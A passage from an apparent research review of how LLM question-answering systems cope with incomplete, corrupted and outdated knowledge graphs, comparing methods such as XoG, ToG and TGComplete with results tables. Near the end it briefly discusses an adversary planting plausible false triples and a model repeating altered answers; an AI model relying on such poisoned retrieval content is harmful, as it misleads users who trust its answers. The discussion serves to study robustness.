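Text support is also a poor test of whether a triple is true. Between 76% and 96% of the correct triples that the systems proposed had no single passage supporting them, even after a search of all 6,040 articles in the collection. As a result, TGComplete rejected many true triples, which made up 24% of its rejections on CWQ and 50% on WebQSP. Those shares are higher than the shares of exact matches among the triples it accepted. This makes the filter's benefit less certain, but it doesn't show that the filter was worse than chance, because Kang and colleagues seem to have used a looser definition of "correct" for the rejected triples.

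To test abstention directly, researchers would delete a necessary fact from the graph and count "I don't know" as the right response. The accuracy scores that Xu, Kang and their colleagues used give no credit for a refusal, and GoG's program responds to "unknown" by searching one hop further. Gui and colleagues rewarded refusals in FaithRL, but they removed text documents, not triples.

### Filling gaps from patterns in the graph

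Patterns in the graph can also indicate what is missing. *Explore-over-Graph* (El Khatib and Difallah, 2026) uses these patterns to propose candidates, and a language model chooses among them. The system, XoG, first breaks the question into sub-questions, then extends its paths in two steps.

To find relations, a program counts how often entities of each type have each relation. If most people in a graph have a "spouse" relation, for example, the program can suggest it for a person with no recorded spouse. The language model then picks the relevant relations from groups of about 30.

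The program finds entities using graph embeddings, which represent each entity and relation as a list of numbers. Training adjusts the numbers so that triples in the graph score higher than other triples. The program can then score every possible ending for an incomplete triple, such as (Prince William, spouse, ?), and pass the best candidates to the language model.

El Khatib and Difallah used Xu and colleagues' deletion method to test both older models and models from 2026. The scores below are Hits@1, and "deleted" means that 40% of the necessary triples had been removed.

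| Model and dataset | No graph | ToG, deleted | XoG, deleted | XoG, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, WebQSP | 79.1% | 78.6% | 83.8% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.5, CWQ | 74.0% | 74.1% | 75.9% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, WebQSP | 80.7% | 78.6% | 85.4% | 89.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, CWQ | 62.8% | 68.2% | 68.8% | 77.6% |

With the damaged graph, ToG helped in only one of the four cases, Claude Opus 4.8 on CWQ. XoG did better than answering from memory in all four, though its 1.9-point gain for GPT-5.5 on CWQ could be chance. A complete graph still added 6 to 15 points for these stronger models.

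The paper also reports that XoG beats GoG by about 11 points on both datasets with GPT-3.5, but this comparison is less reliable. El Khatib and Difallah copied GoG's scores from Xu and colleagues, who had measured 38.8% on CWQ for GPT-3.5 without a graph. El Khatib and Difallah's own figure for that baseline is 54.1%. More lenient scoring or a different version of the model could explain much of XoG's lead. Plan-on-Graph, which El Khatib and Difallah ran themselves, scored only two points below XoG on CWQ.

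Predicting missing entities seems to be the most important part of XoG. With 40% of the necessary triples deleted, turning it off lowered accuracy on WebQSP from 77.6% to 62.0%. But the predictions get worse as the graph loses triples. The correct entity ranked second on average with the complete graph, 15th with 40% deleted, and 51st with 80% deleted. About nine in ten of XoG's errors at 40% deletion occurred because the right answer was not in the paths it had found.

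El Khatib and Difallah say the recovered facts come from the graph's structure instead of the model's memory. This is only partly true, because the model can use its memory to pick the right name from a list of candidates. A predicted triple is still a guess. A path that uses one is not valid, and a reader can't look up the step to confirm it.

Random deletion can also make some questions impossible to answer from what remains. Zhou (2025), in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, introduced BRINK, a benchmark that removes triples but leaves each question answerable from the others. Zhou found that existing methods reasoned poorly when facts were missing and often relied on memorized answers. In El Khatib and Difallah's results on BRINK, XoG's F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.52 when triples were missing, while StructGPT's fell from 0.81 to 0.40. The best system trained on the task fell only from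 0.79 to 0.68, so training may help a model find another route.

### Wrong triples

A false triple causes a different problem, because a path through it looks complete. Sui and colleagues tested this with OKGQA-P, a version of their long-answer benchmark in which a program damages a chosen share of the graph's triples. It uses four kinds of damage, illustrated here with the true triples (Einstein, born in, Ulm) and (Einstein, field, physics):

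| Damage | What the program does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Relation swapping | Exchanges the relations of two triples | (Einstein, field, Ulm) |
| Relation replacement | Substitutes a similar but wrong relation | (Einstein, died in, Ulm) |
| Edge rewiring | Connects the relation to a different entity | (Einstein, born in, Tokyo) |
| Edge deletion | Removes the triple | No birthplace |

When the prompt contained separate triples or paths, the answers' FActScore fell steadily as the program altered more triples. Once it had altered about half of them, the answers were less factual than those the model gave by reasoning from memory. With relation replacement, the graph improved the answers only until about 40% of the triples had been altered. Connected subgraphs held up better than triples or paths, possibly because the surrounding facts make an odd triple easier to spot.

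Sui and colleagues conclude that graphs remain useful in practice, since a source such as Wikidata is unlikely to be half wrong. This is reasonable for long answers about well-known subjects, where a model can ignore a triple that makes no sense and one error affects only one claim among many. But a short answer can depend on a single triple, and longer reasoning paths add more chances for error. If 5% of triples are false, a three-hop path has about a 14% chance of including a false one.

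The damage in OKGQA-P is also mostly random, whereas someone planting false triples would choose plausible ones. Dell'Oro's experiment, in which GPT-4.1-nano often repeated plausible altered answers, is closer to that case. A planted triple is in the graph, so checking whether a path is valid can't detect it.

### Outdated triples

Random deletion doesn't reproduce how real graphs become outdated, so in *Debate over Mixed-knowledge*, Liu, Shao and colleagues (2026) built a dataset from real changes to the facts. Kang and colleagues tested GoG and TGComplete on 200 of its questions, some of which needed facts from 2025. GoG answered 13.5% correctly and TGComplete 14.5%. Qwen2.5-7B dates from 2024, so its training data could not have included the newest facts.

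A check for contradictions can keep a stale triple in the graph. TGComplete rejects a new triple if the graph already has a different value for a relation that should have only one, such as "capital" or "spouse". If the graph still lists someone's former husband, the check would reject a triple naming the current one.

A visible path can help a person find this kind of error. Sun and colleagues asked ToG for the spring training stadium of the team whose mascot is the Phillie Phanatic, and it followed this path:

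Phillie Phanatic → team → Philadelphia Phillies → arena stadium → Bright House Field

The stadium's name was out of date. The model traced the error back along the path to the last triple and identified the new name as Spectrum Field. The user could then correct that triple and ask again.

But the correction came from the model's memory and was also out of date. The stadium had become BayCare Ballpark in 2021, two years before Sun and colleagues published the example. The path showed which fact to check, but finding the current name required a newer source.
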